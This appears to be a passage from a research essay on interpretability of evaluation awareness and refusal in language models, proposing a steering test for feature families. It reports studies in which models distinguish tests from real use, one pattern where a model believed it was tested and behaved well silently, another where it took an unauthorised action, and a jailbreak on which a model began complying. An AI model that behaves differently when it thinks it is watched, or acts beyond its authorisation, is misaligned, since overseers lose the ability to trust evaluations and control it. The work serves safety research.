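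Some features that seem to recognise tests may just recognise their format. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked 37 open models to tell tests from real use. They measured the chance that a model gives a random test a higher score than a random real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. The best model reached 0.714. On a set of 5,733 prompts that included tests in a casual style and real requests in the style of a benchmark, the best result fell to 0.622, and some models that had done well were close to guessing.

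A small study of sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 3 1B shows how this could mislead a search for families. One feature, number 547, had an average activation of 23.1 on tests and 15.9 on real requests, so it looked like a feature for tests. Here are its activations by format, with those of another feature:

| Prompts | Feature 547 | Feature 15800 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, benchmark format | 1.6 | 12.3 |
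| Real requests, benchmark format | 1.0–2.7 | 1.5–1.7 |
| Tests, casual format | 44.6 | 0.04 |
| Real requests, casual format | 13.8–46.6 | 1.0–1.1 |

(Ranges cover two sets of prompts.)

Feature 547 responds mostly to format and wording. Feature 15800 distinguishes tests from real requests, but only in benchmark format. A researcher who compared benchmark questions with ordinary chats could easily find a stable, well-connected family of formatting features and mislabel it "evaluation awareness".

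Evaluation awareness may also have several parts. Nayan and colleagues calculated 15 correlations between different measures of it, and only one was significant. The models best at recognising tests were the least affected by how a harmful request was framed.

Steering experiments suggest that a family of evaluation-awareness features would span several layers. Adding a direction at three layers of Llama 3.1 8B at once lowered the score for distinguishing between tests and real use from 0.676 to 0.552, while a random direction changed it by 0.009. Adding a direction at a single layer had almost no effect, but those experiments used three other models, so the number of layers may not be the only reason for the difference. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also studies directions, in six open models, so it doesn't show which features belong together either.

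Anthropic continued this work in 2026, trying attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features as practical tools when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations seem to largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an automatic grouping of written findings rather than features. A trained tool turned activations into short descriptions, and Claude looked for places where these differed from what the model had written or went beyond it. Claude then sorted the findings into patterns, and people reviewed them. In one pattern, the descriptions indicated that the model thought it was being tested and behaved well without saying so. In another, they indicated the same belief,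 but the model took an unauthorised action. The same belief can therefore lead to opposite behaviour, so features that represent a test may need to be in a different family from those that determine the response.

### Why are these behaviours harder than capitals?

An attribution graph can explain the first token of a short answer, such as the name of a capital, but refusing, flattering or behaving well during a test can take many sentences. The word "I" is a convenient place to start when studying refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but a model can also begin to comply and refuse later. Sycophantic praise can come before an answer or around it. A researcher would need graphs for several tokens, and a rule for choosing them, to cover a whole reply.

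Freezing attention can even reverse the apparent role of a group of features. On one jailbreak prompt, Haiku began to comply, then refused at the start of its second sentence with the word "However". Lindsey and colleagues switched off the features that respond to the start of a new sentence. With attention patterns frozen, the model mostly refused directly, without "However". When attention could change, the model kept complying. These features therefore help determine whether the model refuses, although the graph suggested that they only affect how it refuses.

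The capitals task also offers an obvious check, since a Texas group should make answers about Texas more likely. We have no comparable list of the features that belong to refusal or sycophancy. Some of these features may be rare enough to be merged into larger groups, and others may be inactive on the prompts where their absence matters.

### Labels are not a complete answer key

Researchers might try to solve this by labelling features with a language model and checking whether the groups match the labels. Peel, Larremore and Clauset showed in 2017 why this is risky for networks in general. A mismatch between the groups an algorithm finds and the nodes' metadata (known labels, such as a person's job or office) can mean that the algorithm has failed, but it can also mean that the labels are irrelevant to the ties, that the labels and groups describe different aspects of the network, or that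 the network has no detectable groups.

A model could have 12 features that cover four kinds of harm, with one feature for each kind that detects the subject, one that recognises a harmful request, and one that promotes a refusal. Grouping the features by kind of harm gives four groups of three, and grouping them by step in the circuit gives three groups of four. Both partitions are correct, but no two features are together in both, so the adjusted Rand index between them is −0.28, which is worse than chance. If a researcher had labelled the features by kind of harm, a blockmodel that found the three steps perfectly would seem to have failed.

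Mangold and Roth's comparison of description lengths can show that both sets of labels fit the ties better than shuffled labels do, but not that either set controls behaviour. The medical-advice experiment is a reason not to infer control from labels, so the decisive test has to involve steering.

### A test for refusal

Refusal is the best behaviour to start with because it is fairly easy to judge. The test could use a small open model with public transcoders and five kinds of request that the model reliably refuses but could answer with little harm, such as requests for fake reviews or personal insults. For each request, the researcher would write another on the same subject that the model answers, such as how to recognise fake reviews. Each pair would come in both a casual and a benchmark format, so that an effect of format isn't mistaken for an effect of refusal.

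The researcher would find the groups using three kinds of request and keep the other two for testing. This is stricter than holding out a few prompts of each kind, because a group of features about fake reviews wouldn't help with insults. The researcher would have to fix the rules for building the graphs, fitting the blockmodel and choosing a group beforehand. One reasonable choice is a nested, weighted SBM that allows for layers and uses one group-to-group table for all the prompts. The candidate family would be the group with the largest total influence towards refusal on refused requests, after subtracting its influence on the matched ones. Nobody would read the feature descriptions until the end.

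Some features in the family may be active only on the new kinds of request. The blockmodel can place these features without being refitted, by assigning each one to the group that makes its edges most probable under the existing table. Half of the new prompts would be used to place the features and the other half to test the family. This is the most direct test of the idea of a role, because the new features may share neither a subject nor any activity with the old ones.

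The prediction is that, on the new kinds of request, suppressing the family will make the model comply more often, and amplifying it will make the model refuse more of the matched harmless requests. Requiring both effects guards against accepting a group like "medication safety deflection", which changed behaviour strongly but in the wrong direction. Attention should be free to change during steering, and the judge should read whole replies and count incoherent ones separately, because damage to the model could otherwise be mistaken for compliance.

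For comparison, the researcher would steer 199 random groups, matched to the family for size, layers, activation and total influence on the output. If k of them have an effect at least as large as the family's, the chance of such a result under random grouping is approximately

p = (1 + k) / 200

With 9 or fewer such groups, p is at most 0.05. The family should pass this test both when it is suppressed and when it is amplified, at steering strengths chosen on the first three kinds of request.

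A second comparison group would contain the same number of features, chosen because their decoder vectors align most closely with the refusal direction. If steering these features works just as well, searching the connections between features adds nothing for controlling refusal. The researcher could also check membership by replacing a random half of the family with matched features from outside it and repeating the steering. If the effect stays the same, there is little reason to think the replaced features belonged together.

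If the family works on the first three kinds of request but not on the new ones, its features are probably specific to particular subjects. If the blockmodel finds no suitable group, the result is harder to interpret, and the researcher should add an artificial family of similar size and strength to the graphs to test whether the method could have detected a real one.
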